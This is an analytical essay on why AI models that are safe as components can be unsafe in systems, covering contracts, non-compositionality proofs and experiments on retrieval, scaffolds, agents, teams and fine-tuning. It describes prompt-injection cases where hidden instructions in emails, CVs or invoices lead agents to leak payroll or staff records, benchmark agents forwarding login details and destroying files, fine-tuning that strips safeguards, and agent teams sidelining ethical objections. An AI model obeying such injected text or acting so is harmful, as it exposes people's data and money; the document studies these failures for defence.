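Each letter stands for a set of possible histories of the system, ∩ means "both", ∪ means "either", and ¬ means "not". Each guarantee has the form "if A holds, then G holds", so it rules out no histories in which A fails.

The first line means that the system meets both guarantees. The second means that the surroundings have to satisfy both assumptions only in histories that the guarantees haven't ruled out. This is because, as *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) explains, one contract may guarantee part of what the other assumes.

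In the castings cell, for example, one contract covers the stopping chain, from the light curtain to the brakes. It assumes that the gripper and casting together weigh no more than 40 kg, and guarantees that the arm stops within 0.60 seconds of someone breaking a beam. The other covers the position of the curtain. A person walking at 1600 mm per second takes 0.625 seconds to get from the curtain to the hazard. The contract therefore assumes that nobody walks faster than that and that the arm stops within 0.625 seconds, and guarantees that nobody reaches the arm while it is moving.

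An arm that stops within 0.60 seconds also stops within 0.625, so the first guarantee *discharges* part of the second assumption. The whole cell now assumes only that its surroundings provide a load of at most 40 kg and a walking speed of at most 1600 mm per second, so the factory doesn't need to know the stopping time.

Now suppose the factory fits the heavier gripper. The supplier issues a new contract, which allows 60 kg but guarantees a stop only within 0.90 seconds. The parts can meet both contracts while the arm still takes longer than 0.625 seconds to stop. Stopping within 0.625 seconds therefore becomes part of the assumption for the whole cell, which is now safe only if the arm stops sooner than its supplier guarantees, and nothing in the factory ensures that it will.

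The theory also includes a test for replacing a part. According to Benveniste and colleagues, a new part can replace the old one if it assumes no more than the old one did and guarantees at least as much. Better average performance isn't enough to pass this test. In Schnurr's hospital example, the update to System A improved its accuracy for elderly patients but changed what its scores meant, so System A no longer guaranteed what Systems B and C assumed.

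Composition can fail because an assumption is false in the new setting, because the property isn't compositional, or because several parts fail from the same cause. The remedies differ, so it helps to distinguish these failures.

### Assumptions that are false in the new setting

Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the subsystem differed in important ways on the airliner and that pilots didn't know about the differences. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was out of service for well over a year. The evidence from the tanker could have been accurate and still not have applied to the airliner.

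The payment assistant could have a similar gap between two of its parts. Suppose its payment step assumes that each account number belongs to the supplier named on the invoice, but the check before it guarantees only that the supplier's name is on an approved list. A thief who submits an invoice with an approved supplier's name and a different account number would be paid, even though both parts work as their builders promised. If the builders had written out the two contracts, someone comparing them would have seen the mismatch before any money moved.

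Benveniste and colleagues consider this the main practical benefit of contracts. They write that designers routinely rely on hidden assumptions about other parts of a system, and that problems often arise in supply chains because a supplier received an incomplete description of the conditions of use. These descriptions typically omit failure modes, failure rates and interference through shared resources.

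It is hard to write an assumption about a foundation model that anyone can check, because inputs such as a thief's invoices have no equivalent of a robot's maximum load. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) accept that contracts for learned components will often have to state probabilities or ranges. They treat such a contract as a record of what engineers expect, not as a guarantee in itself.

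In the theory of Benveniste and colleagues, a test can show that a component violates its contract but not that the component meets it. Proving that it does is sometimes possible using a simplified description of the component, but this is much easier for a light curtain than for a large language model.

### Parts that are safe apart and unsafe together

A combination of parts can be dangerous even when every part meets its contract and every assumption holds. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that this can happen when the capabilities of AI agents combine. In Spera's model, each agent has a set of capabilities, and rules specify which further capabilities those capabilities yield. An agent is safe if no sequence of rules leads it to a forbidden capability.

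The proof needs three capabilities, *a*, *b* and *c*, and one rule, that *a* and *b* together yield *c*. Only *c* is forbidden. An agent that has only *a* can't use the rule, so it is safe, and so is an agent that has only *b*. Together the two agents have both *a* and *b*, so they can reach *c*, which makes the pair unsafe.

The result depends on some rules needing more than one ingredient. If every rule needed only one, one of the agents could already reach alone anything the pair could reach together, and checking each agent separately would be enough.

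Suppose an AI office assistant can read private data, receive untrusted text such as incoming email, and send messages outside the company. An attacker emails it a hidden instruction to forward the payroll records to an outside address, and the assistant may obey. This attack fails if any one of the three capabilities is removed. Without access to private data, the assistant has no records to forward. Without untrusted text, the attacker can't deliver the instruction, and without outgoing messages, the records stay in the company.

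A company could unknowingly build an unsafe system from two agents that each passed a safety review. Its recruitment agent reads staff records and applicants' CVs but can't contact anyone outside the company. Its notification agent emails outsiders but can't access records. If someone then lets the recruitment agent ask the notification agent to write to applicants, a CV with hidden instructions could cause the agents to email staff records to an outsider. Testing agents in pairs would catch this case, but it would miss the same attack if three separate agents read the records, read the CVs and sent the emails.

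Spera says openly that the underlying mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied this kind of combination for decades. The claim to novelty is a formal proof for AI agents, along with methods for checking them. (Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the methods.)

The theorem shows that dangerous combinations can exist, but not how often they do. Spera also examined 900 task records from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several capabilities at once. In Spera's example, a travel agent can book a flight only once it has both a price and a visa check. Most useful software has such steps, so 42.6% is not a rate of unsafe combinations. Spera notes that the figure doesn't show that any safety incident occurred. It also relies partly on an automatic labelling rule, and tests on two more benchmarks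 were still pending.

The combined system can still be checked despite the theorem. Spera gives an algorithm that starts with all the agents' capabilities, applies every rule whose required capabilities are present, and repeats until no new capabilities appear. The work grows only in proportion to the size of the list of capabilities and rules. For the office assistant, it takes one step.

The same algorithm can quickly decide whether a given set of capabilities is a *minimal* unsafe set, meaning one that becomes safe if any member is removed. It checks the full set and then checks it again with each capability left out in turn, which takes 21 quick runs for a set of 20. Spera makes this problem look harder than it is by stating that it is coNP-complete, since problems of that class have no known fast solution. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets, however, can take very long. If a forbidden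 result needs 20 ingredients and each can come from either of two tools, there are 2²⁰ such sets, or about a million.

In practice, writing down the rules is more likely to be the difficult part. The algorithm finds the payroll leak only if somebody has already recorded that private data, untrusted text and outgoing messages are dangerous together.

Spera also concludes that better component design can't repair the failure, but that is true only while the rules stay fixed. If a model never obeyed instructions in untrusted text, the rule behind the payroll leak would no longer hold, and the assistant could safely have all three capabilities. No developer can currently show that its model is that reliable, so it is safer to remove a capability or require a person's approval before anything leaves the company.

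### Failures with a shared cause

Integrators often add a second safeguard in case the first one fails. Multiplying the two failure rates gives the combined rate only if the safeguards fail independently. In the specimen safety manual, a model obeyed hidden instructions in 12 of 4,000 test documents, or 0.3%. Suppose a separate filter misses 2% of such documents. With independent failures, the combined rate would be 0.003 × 0.02 = 0.00006, or 6 successful attacks in 100,000.

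That calculation is valid only if the filter is as good at catching the documents that fool the model as it is at catching the rest. The correct formula is:

chance that both fail = chance that the model fails × chance that the filter fails *when the model does*

If the model's 12 failures all involved text disguised as a supplier's notice, the same disguise may work on the filter. Suppose the filter misses half of those documents. The chance that both fail is then 0.003 × 0.5 = 0.0015, or 150 in 100,000, which is 25 times the first estimate. If the filter misses all of them, the rate is 300 in 100,000, the same as without the filter. The separate test results are compatible with any of these figures, so an integrator who has only those results can't rely on a rate below 300 in 100,000.

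Adding failure rates, as in the light curtain's stopping chain, is much less vulnerable to this problem, because the chance that at least one part fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances, however closely the failures are linked. Links between failures matter most where safety depends on one part working when another has failed.

Shared causes of failure are particularly likely in software. Two gas valves of the same make seldom stick in the same hour, but two copies of a program have the same flaw and fail on the same input. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that many hardware safety techniques assume random breakdowns, whereas software failures are systematic, and argues that applying those techniques to AI models is unlikely to reveal the design problems that cause harm. Shared failures are an obvious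 concern when a filter is built on the same foundation model as the assistant it protects.

Kroll and colleagues add that the failure rates people multiply are often only assertions, sometimes from the component's own manufacturer, and that people then use the tiny result to justify ignoring the risk. Four safeguards, each with an asserted failure rate of 1 in 100, would give a combined rate of 1 in 100 million. Nobody could confirm that rate by testing, and a single weakness shared by the safeguards would make it meaningless.

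### Leveson's case that safety belongs to the system

*A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argues that safety is an *emergent* property, one that exists only at the level of the whole system. An engineer can study a single valve to establish its reliability, meaning how dependably it does what its specification requires. But calling the valve safe is meaningless without reference to the plant around it. A valve that always closes when it loses power is a good choice for a furnace's gas supply but a dangerous one for its cooling water.

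According to Leveson, engineers who analyse parts separately assume that there are no feedback loops between the parts, that each part behaves the same alone as in the whole, and that the parts fit together in simple ways. These assumptions worked well for older mechanical systems. Software allows far more interactions, so accidents can happen even when no part has failed.

Leveson's example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. The sensors in its legs could give a brief false signal of touchdown before the lander reached the ground. The descent software treated such a signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The software followed its specification, but according to Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, that specification left out an early requirement to ignore brief false signals. The review board found that nobody had tested the touchdown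 software with the lander in its flight configuration. This account of the crash is probable but unproven, because the lander sent back no data during its descent.

Supporters of contracts could also cite this accident as evidence. The software assumed that a touchdown signal meant touchdown, but the sensors didn't guarantee that. Two written contracts would have exposed the conflict. But somebody had already written down the crucial requirement, and it got lost between one document and the next. Leveson argues that design errors like this can stem from poor control over the development process, which no component's contract covers.

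Kroll and colleagues apply this argument to AI. They argue that benchmark scores, robustness tests and alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) provide evidence about a component, and that this evidence is necessary but does not establish safety by itself. One of their examples is a model that helped allocate extra care to high-risk patients. It used the cost of past treatment to measure how ill people were. Because less money is spent on Black patients in the United States than on others with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved the problem.

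They also object to treating a foundation model as one simple component, since that hides the many inputs and human decisions that went into it. This objection is sound, but it doesn't make evidence about the model useless. An integrator can treat a robot's controller as one component despite its thousands of lines of code, as long as the supplier's claims about its behaviour hold in the cell. But few such claims are available for foundation models.

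### Why engineers still divide systems into parts

Even if safety exists only at the level of the whole, testing only the whole soon becomes unmanageable. Suppose a system has six parts, each with ten conditions that matter. Testing the whole system means covering a million combinations. If engineers can test the parts separately and then check that their contracts fit, they have only 60 conditions to test. When one part changes, they can repeat its ten tests and the checks on its connections, whereas without contracts any of the million results might be out of date.

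Leaving problems until the parts are put together also causes delays. Benveniste and colleagues cite a 2008 survey of the car industry in which 63% of integration and testing tasks ran late, compared with about 30% of architecture and specification tasks. They argue that writing out assumptions lets engineers find incompatible parts much earlier.

Zheng and colleagues agree with much of Leveson's diagnosis. They write that a model's strong benchmark score doesn't show that the system around it behaves correctly, and they call for a shift from evaluating models to assuring systems. But they propose to assure a system by dividing it into parts. Engineers would state contracts for the parts, verify those that are simple enough, and check that each assumption stays valid as information passes from one part to the next.

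The disagreement with Leveson is therefore smaller than it looks. Leveson accepts that engineers may build systems from modules, but wants the analysis to start from the dangers of the whole system and work down to requirements on the parts. Robot integrators already work partly this way, since they assess the risks of the finished application before deciding that its protective stop needs performance level d.

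For a system built on a foundation model, working downwards can greatly reduce what the model has to guarantee. The builder of the payment assistant could try to show that the model never obeys a hidden instruction, but nobody can currently do that. The builder could instead add a short program that compares every account number with an approved list and blocks any payment that doesn't match. The program's contract assumes that the list is correct, that the assistant can't alter it and that every payment passes through the program. It assumes nothing about the model, so the guarantee holds even if the model obeys every hidden instruction it reads.

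Engineers can check those assumptions by ordinary means, such as restricting access to the list and requiring a second person to approve changes to it. But the program wouldn't stop the assistant from paying a genuine supplier twice, so the builder would need another safeguard for that, with its own assumptions.

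## What experiments show when models are built into systems

Spera's proof does not establish how often safe parts form an unsafe system in practice, or how much an ordinary change reduces safety. Researchers can measure this by testing a model, changing one thing that an integrator would change, and running the same tests again. The builder of the payment assistant, for example, gives a model documents to read, puts it in a scaffold, lets it move money, and keeps revising its prompts and tools after launch. The builder may also divide the work among several agents or fine-tune the model on old invoices.

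### Adding documents

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation to connect a model to their own documents. A search program finds the passages most relevant to a user's question, and the model receives them with the question. If the passages are harmless, one might expect the answers to be at least as safe as they would be without them.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions that a model should refuse. Each model answered the questions once on its own and once with the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and a separate model judged whether the answers were unsafe. Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the documents. The share of unsafe answers from Meta's Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

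The search rarely turned up dangerous material, although even an encyclopedia describes malware. An and colleagues had two models label the retrieved paragraphs and found unsafe content in only 5.3% of the sets of five. The table shows how often some of the tested models gave unsafe answers after receiving these paragraphs.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
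| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate is:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

About four fifths of its unsafe answers therefore came from safe documents. Cleaning up the document collection would probably have left the rate near 8%.

In a sample of these answers, An and colleagues saw models use harmless information in harmful ways. One model turned a passage about why people deny climate change, and how to answer them, into a speech promoting denial. Models also added their own knowledge, although they were told to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that summarising sources is too unlike the situations in which models learn to refuse, but they didn't test this.

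Gemma-7B appeared to become safer with safe documents, probably only because it was bad at using documents. In a separate test, it refused 22.2% of harmless questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed, so the effect isn't inevitable. The ranking of the models stayed mostly the same, so testing the bare models can still help an integrator choose one, even if their scores no longer hold in the full system.

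The models date from 2023 and 2024. The experiment also introduced the documents and an instruction to answer from them at the same time. The instruction may explain part of the rise, but not all of it, because adding more documents tended to make the models even less safe. *Information Retrieval Induced Safety Degradation in AI Agents* reports the same trend as agents move from no outside sources to Wikipedia and then to open web search.

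### Adding a scaffold

The largest experiment on scaffolds had more mixed results. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models on four benchmarks, which measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers in total. Gringras published the main hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting the data.

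In the first scaffold, called ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator. In the second, another copy of the model criticises the draft answer, and the first copy may revise it once. The third, called map-reduce, splits the question into sub-questions, answers them in separate model calls, and combines the results in a final call.

Without a scaffold, 75.9% of answers were safe. ReAct and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, less than the 2 points that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as negligible in practice. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

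Much of that loss came from a fault in how the scaffold passed information between its parts. Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and when the models split up a question they nearly always left out the answer options. The intermediate calls therefore answered an open question, and the final call had to turn their answers into a choice. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 through map-reduce, and 186 through map-reduce with the options restored. But GPT-5.2 recovered only 40% of its loss, and Llama 4 recovered none.

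#### Why the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in the results each factor explained. The type of scaffold explained 0.5%, and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. The first figure is easy to check roughly. Count each safe answer as 1 and each unsafe answer as 0. With about 73.7% of all answers safe, the variance is:

0.737 × 0.263 = 0.194

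The safe rates for the four set-ups were 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%. Their variance is about 0.00086. Dividing this by 0.194 gives 0.4%, close to the published figure. Three of the rates are nearly equal, and the drop of about 7 points in the fourth is small compared with the differences between questions.

Scores differ much more between benchmarks. Without a scaffold, models gave a safe answer 90.8% of the time on bias but 33.8% on sycophancy. Each test has its own definition of "safe", so the 15.1% reflects differences between tests rather than anything an integrator changes.

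The format of the questions had a larger effect than most scaffolds. Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of safe answers on sycophancy was 33.7% in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form, and on bias it was 94.3% and 99.2%. A multiple-choice question includes the sycophantic answer as an option, which may make a model more likely to give it. The scoring also differed, because a program read the chosen letter while another model judged the open-ended answers. The gap therefore reflects the whole measuring procedure and doesn't show that the models had become safer.

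Results depended more on what the scaffold sent the model than on how many times it called the model. Sending the complete question to three calls and combining their answers made little difference. On multiple-choice questions, the models got 772 out of 1,100 right or safe both with and without the extra calls. On open questions, they got 837 with them and 843 without.

On average, two common scaffolds left the scores almost unchanged, which counts against a strong version of the robotics lesson, in which any scaffold makes the model's test results worthless. But an integrator deploys a specific model, and its scores can change much more than the average. Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy 16.8 points less often with map-reduce than without it, while Llama 4 resisted it 18.8 points more often. The average change across the five models in that comparison was 0.4 points.

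The critic had a small effect on average, but it reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions that come with a passage containing the answer. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and changed only the wording of the review instructions. Strict instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy on the bias benchmark for all six models, by between 2.3 and 22.0 points, and models more often replied that they couldn't tell even when the passage contained the answer. Equally strict instructions to look for misconceptions improved truthfulness. An integrator who adds a review step for safety can therefore make the system less accurate.

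The scaffolds were simple and had no outside tools, and the benchmarks don't cover more dangerous behaviour, such as help with weapons. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Leaving out that model reduces the loss under map-reduce to 5.6 points.

### Giving an agent authority to act

In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can do damage because it can change files, run code, fetch web pages and write emails. In each of 120 cases, the agent came across hostile text in a file, an email or a web page while doing ordinary professional work in a field such as finance or law. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action. They ran the agents on isolated machines and intercepted anything the agents tried to send out.

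The attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75.0% against GPT-5.1, with three other models in between. Wei and colleagues then ran Sonnet 4.6 in two other agent frameworks, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and concluded that safety depends on the combination of model and framework. The percentages support that conclusion only weakly because they are based on few cases.

| Model and framework | Attack success | Count that fits |
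|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw | 40.0% | 48 of 120 |
| Sonnet 4.6 in NemoClaw | 45.8% | 33 of 72 |
| Sonnet 4.6 in Nanobot | 48.6% | 35 of 72 |
| GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw | 75.0% | 90 of 120 |

The success rates in the smaller comparisons fit 72 cases better than 120. No whole number of successes out of 120 gives 48.6%, since 58 would be 48.3% and 59 would be 49.2%. The NemoClaw total could be 55 of 120, but its separate rates for files, emails and web pages (58.3%, 58.3% and 20.8%) fit 24 cases each, or 72 in total, not 40 each. This conflicts with the total of 2,520 trials that Wei and colleagues report, which is exactly what seven combinations of model and framework would need with 120 cases and three trials per case.

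The 8.6-point difference between Nanobot (72 cases) and OpenClaw (120 cases) has a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +23 points if the two sets are treated as independent samples, so the framework might make no difference. The two sets may also contain different mixes of professional fields, because Nanobot's 24 cases per channel match what three of the five fields would supply, and some fields were much easier to attack than others. The 35-point difference between Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 has an interval from about 23 to 47 points, so the choice of model clearly mattered.

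Changing the agent's surroundings had a larger effect than changing the framework, though the test was very small. In eight cases, Wei and colleagues replaced coworkers' names in the workspace with job titles. Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 planted secrets before the change and 19 after it.

Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded login details or destroyed files in OpenClaw, whereas GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the cases designed to provoke it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on the model itself, but the benchmark has only about 15 cases of each kind. A model that failed 18% of the time would still have roughly a 1 in 20 chance of passing all 15.

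All these rates come from agents that could already act, so they don't measure how much the ability to act adds to the risk. They also overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the researchers refined their attacks against leading models until the attacks worked.

### Updating parts of the scaffold one at a time

Integrators usually keep changing a system after launch, and some agents now revise their own scaffolds as they gain experience. A careful integrator would test each update before accepting it. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether testing each update is enough. The paper uses "harness" to mean much the same as "scaffold".

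In their example, one update adds Bob to a group that may use the company's bank accounts, and another stores a bank account in the agent's memory. Bob can access the account only when both updates are in place. The example has the same structure as Spera's proof, and *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a similar theorem.

To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues tested pairs of updates to an agent's memory, prompts, reusable procedures and tools. None of the updates came from an attacker. The agent handled each request with the original scaffold, with each update alone, and with both. A pair qualified only if the agent stayed safe in the first three runs and neither update made it less useful.

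| Benchmark | Qualifying pairs | Unsafe together | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe only when all three were present.

A model can behave differently from one run to the next, so a chance lapse in the last run could look like an interaction. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule this out by checking the agent's actions, including its tool calls, for evidence that the failure depended on both updates. The rates are still hard to generalise because they come from a single model, Qwen3-32B, and differ roughly tenfold between benchmarks. The highest rate is based on only 11 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

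Even the lowest rate could matter in a system that changes often. Suppose an integrator makes four updates each to the memory, the prompts and the tools. That gives 48 pairs of updates to different parts. If each pair had an independent 1.5% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe pair would be about 52%. Real pairs aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. With three parts and n stored updates in each, there are 3n² pairs and n³ sets of three, so the total rises from 112 combinations with four updates per part to 9,200 with twenty. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose checking combinations only as they come into use, which is a form of monitoring.

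### Putting several agents in a team

Some integrators divide a job among several copies of the same model, each with its own role. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents, a project manager and eight programmers. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models, and some of the researchers work for Anthropic.

In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to decide which to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching the 27 needed to reach 95% costs at least $1,445 per patient, while a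 system that keeps to the budget can treat only 14 people and so misses at least half the cases.

Software from teams of agents missed more sepsis patients than software from a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases, or about 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A small gap on one task therefore does not show that a model will have a small gap on another.

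Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. The programmers worked on their own modules, and often none of them ran the finished program on real data. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points when the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association, and it depends on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts. The link was much weaker on the news task.

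The evidence on the remedies is better, because the researchers assigned them. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any part of it, raised the sepsis score by an estimated 26 points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points and was the most reliable remedy overall. The programmer in charge has much the same job as the integrator of a robot cell.

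An earlier experiment by an overlapping group had suggested that better models might solve the problem. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave teams and single agents 12 tasks that set business goals against ethics. Teams running Opus 4.1 did better on business than single agents but worse on ethics. Some agents objected to unethical proposals, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Human raters who judged 74 of the consulting proposals also found the teams' work less ethical, giving it an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

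When Shen and colleagues switched to Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in consulting and on the sepsis task, but not on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues later found large sepsis gaps with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, so the problem is unlikely to go away just because models improve. The two studies organised their teams differently, however, so the comparison isn't exact.

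Neither study shows that teams are generally unsafe. The tasks forced a choice between safety and another goal, and Shen and colleagues found little or no gap with the two OpenAI models they tested. One of these, GPT-4.1, scored low on ethics with or without a team.

### Fine-tuning the model

Unlike the other changes, fine-tuning alters the component itself. Firms usually fine-tune a model to improve its work in a particular field, and may assume that the developer's safety training will remain intact.

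*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tests language models that control a robot attending to patients. It compares medically fine-tuned models with their counterparts and finds that the medical training had no significant overall safety benefit. UltraMedical was consistently safer, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, and the effect on MedGemma depended on the size of the model. The less safe models probably got worse because training on clinical questions rewards a model for answering, which can make it less likely to refuse. UltraMedical's result suggests that a careful developer can avoid this.

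Even harmless training examples can weaken a model's safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which training on school mathematics problems did this to a Llama 2 model. In another experiment, harmless examples containing lists or mathematical formats tended to do the most damage. An invoice is largely a list of numbers, so the builder of the payment assistant has reason to be cautious, although that experiment didn't include invoices.

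*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several proposed explanations for why further training can undo a model's safety training. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or a small share of the model's parameters, so that even a little further training can undo it. The model may also revert towards what it learned from the far larger body of text used in its original training. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites evidence of the effect in several model families and in models adapted for biomedicine, finance and law.

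Very little training can remove a model's safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that researchers removed GPT-4's with only 340 examples chosen for that purpose, far less training than the EU's one-third threshold. Altered models can also reach other organisations, since public libraries offer many fine-tuned models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) warns that organisations may reuse these models without repeating the original safety training.

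### The six changes compared

In the table below, an effect comes from a part if testing that part alone would reveal it, and from an interaction if it appears only when parts are combined.

| Change | Size of effect | Part or interaction? | How far it generalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (An and colleagues) | With safe documents, unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 7.9% for Llama-3-8B and from 0.3% to 0.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mostly interaction | Eight of eleven models did markedly worse, but all date from 2023–24 |
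| Scaffold (Gringras) | 7.3 points lower with map-reduce; 0.8 points lower with each of the other two | Interaction, largely through lost answer options | Six models; averages hide opposite effects; simple scaffolds only |
| Authority to act (Wei and colleagues) | Attack success of 40% to 75% across models and 40.0% to 48.6% across frameworks; effect of authority itself not measured | Mainly the model; framework effect uncertain | Five models in one framework; only one model in the other two, probably on 72 cases |
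| Scaffold updates (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.5% to 18.2% of qualifying pairs unsafe together | Interaction, by design of the test | One model; rates depend heavily on the benchmark |
| Teams (Srinivasan and colleagues) | 1 to 59 points lower on sepsis; 3 to 17 points lower on news | Interaction, partly through diffusion of responsibility | Claude models only; tasks with conflicting goals |
| Fine-tuning (the health attendant benchmark) | No significant overall benefit; some models less safe, one consistently safer | The part, which fine-tuning changes | Weakened safeguards appear in several model families and fields, but not after all fine-tuning |

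## Which safety properties belong to the model itself

In the ClawSafety tests, some models resisted attacks far better than others in the same framework, so an integrator can gain some safety by switching to a supplier with a more resistant model. Researchers disagree about how much safety this choice can add, and about how much of a system's safety the model's developer can settle before anyone builds the system.

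### Misuse and the context a model lacks

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about AI safety without specifying where and how people will use the model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project deadline is close and that the recipient should click the link, and an honest manager could send the same words. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the criminal does not need to show the model. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

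Suppose one in 10,000 requests for an email comes from a phisher. A model that refused all such requests would turn away 9,999 honest users to stop one email that the phisher could have written by hand.

Disinformation works the same way. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use a model's output, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also favour monitoring by the model's host, because an investigator who can read hundreds of requests from one account has far more evidence than a model that judges each request separately.

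In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its surroundings. He rejects blanket statements that exclude either.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own exceptions give him some support. They accept that models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever the user does with it. They also originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that exception because a model can't know whether someone has consented. Even so, they consider a blanket refusal to generate nudes a worthwhile trade-off, unlike a refusal to write emails. By that reasoning, a defence inside the model can still be worthwhile when the model lacks context, as long as it's acceptable to refuse some harmless requests too.

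The essay is also mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and hostile inputs. The payment assistant shows why. When an invoice contains a hidden instruction, the model receives the whole instruction, so a better model could learn to treat it as text rather than a command. But nothing in the invoice can establish whether a new account number belongs to the supplier. To check that, the assistant needs an approved list or a person who phones the supplier.

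### Upstream and downstream safety

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish between upstream and downstream safety. Upstream safety is what developers do about a general model's capabilities, such as testing whether it could help someone make a bomb. Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system where it is used. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people at risk from the same robot are likely to be maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

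It is hard to connect the safety of a component to the safety of the system that uses it. Car engineers have tried to do this with the "safety element out of context" from ISO 26262, a component developed without a specific vehicle in mind. One of the researchers advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker might fit one motor on the rear axle, one for each rear wheel, or a combination of front and rear motors, and analysing every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design. A foundation model has far more possible uses than a motor.

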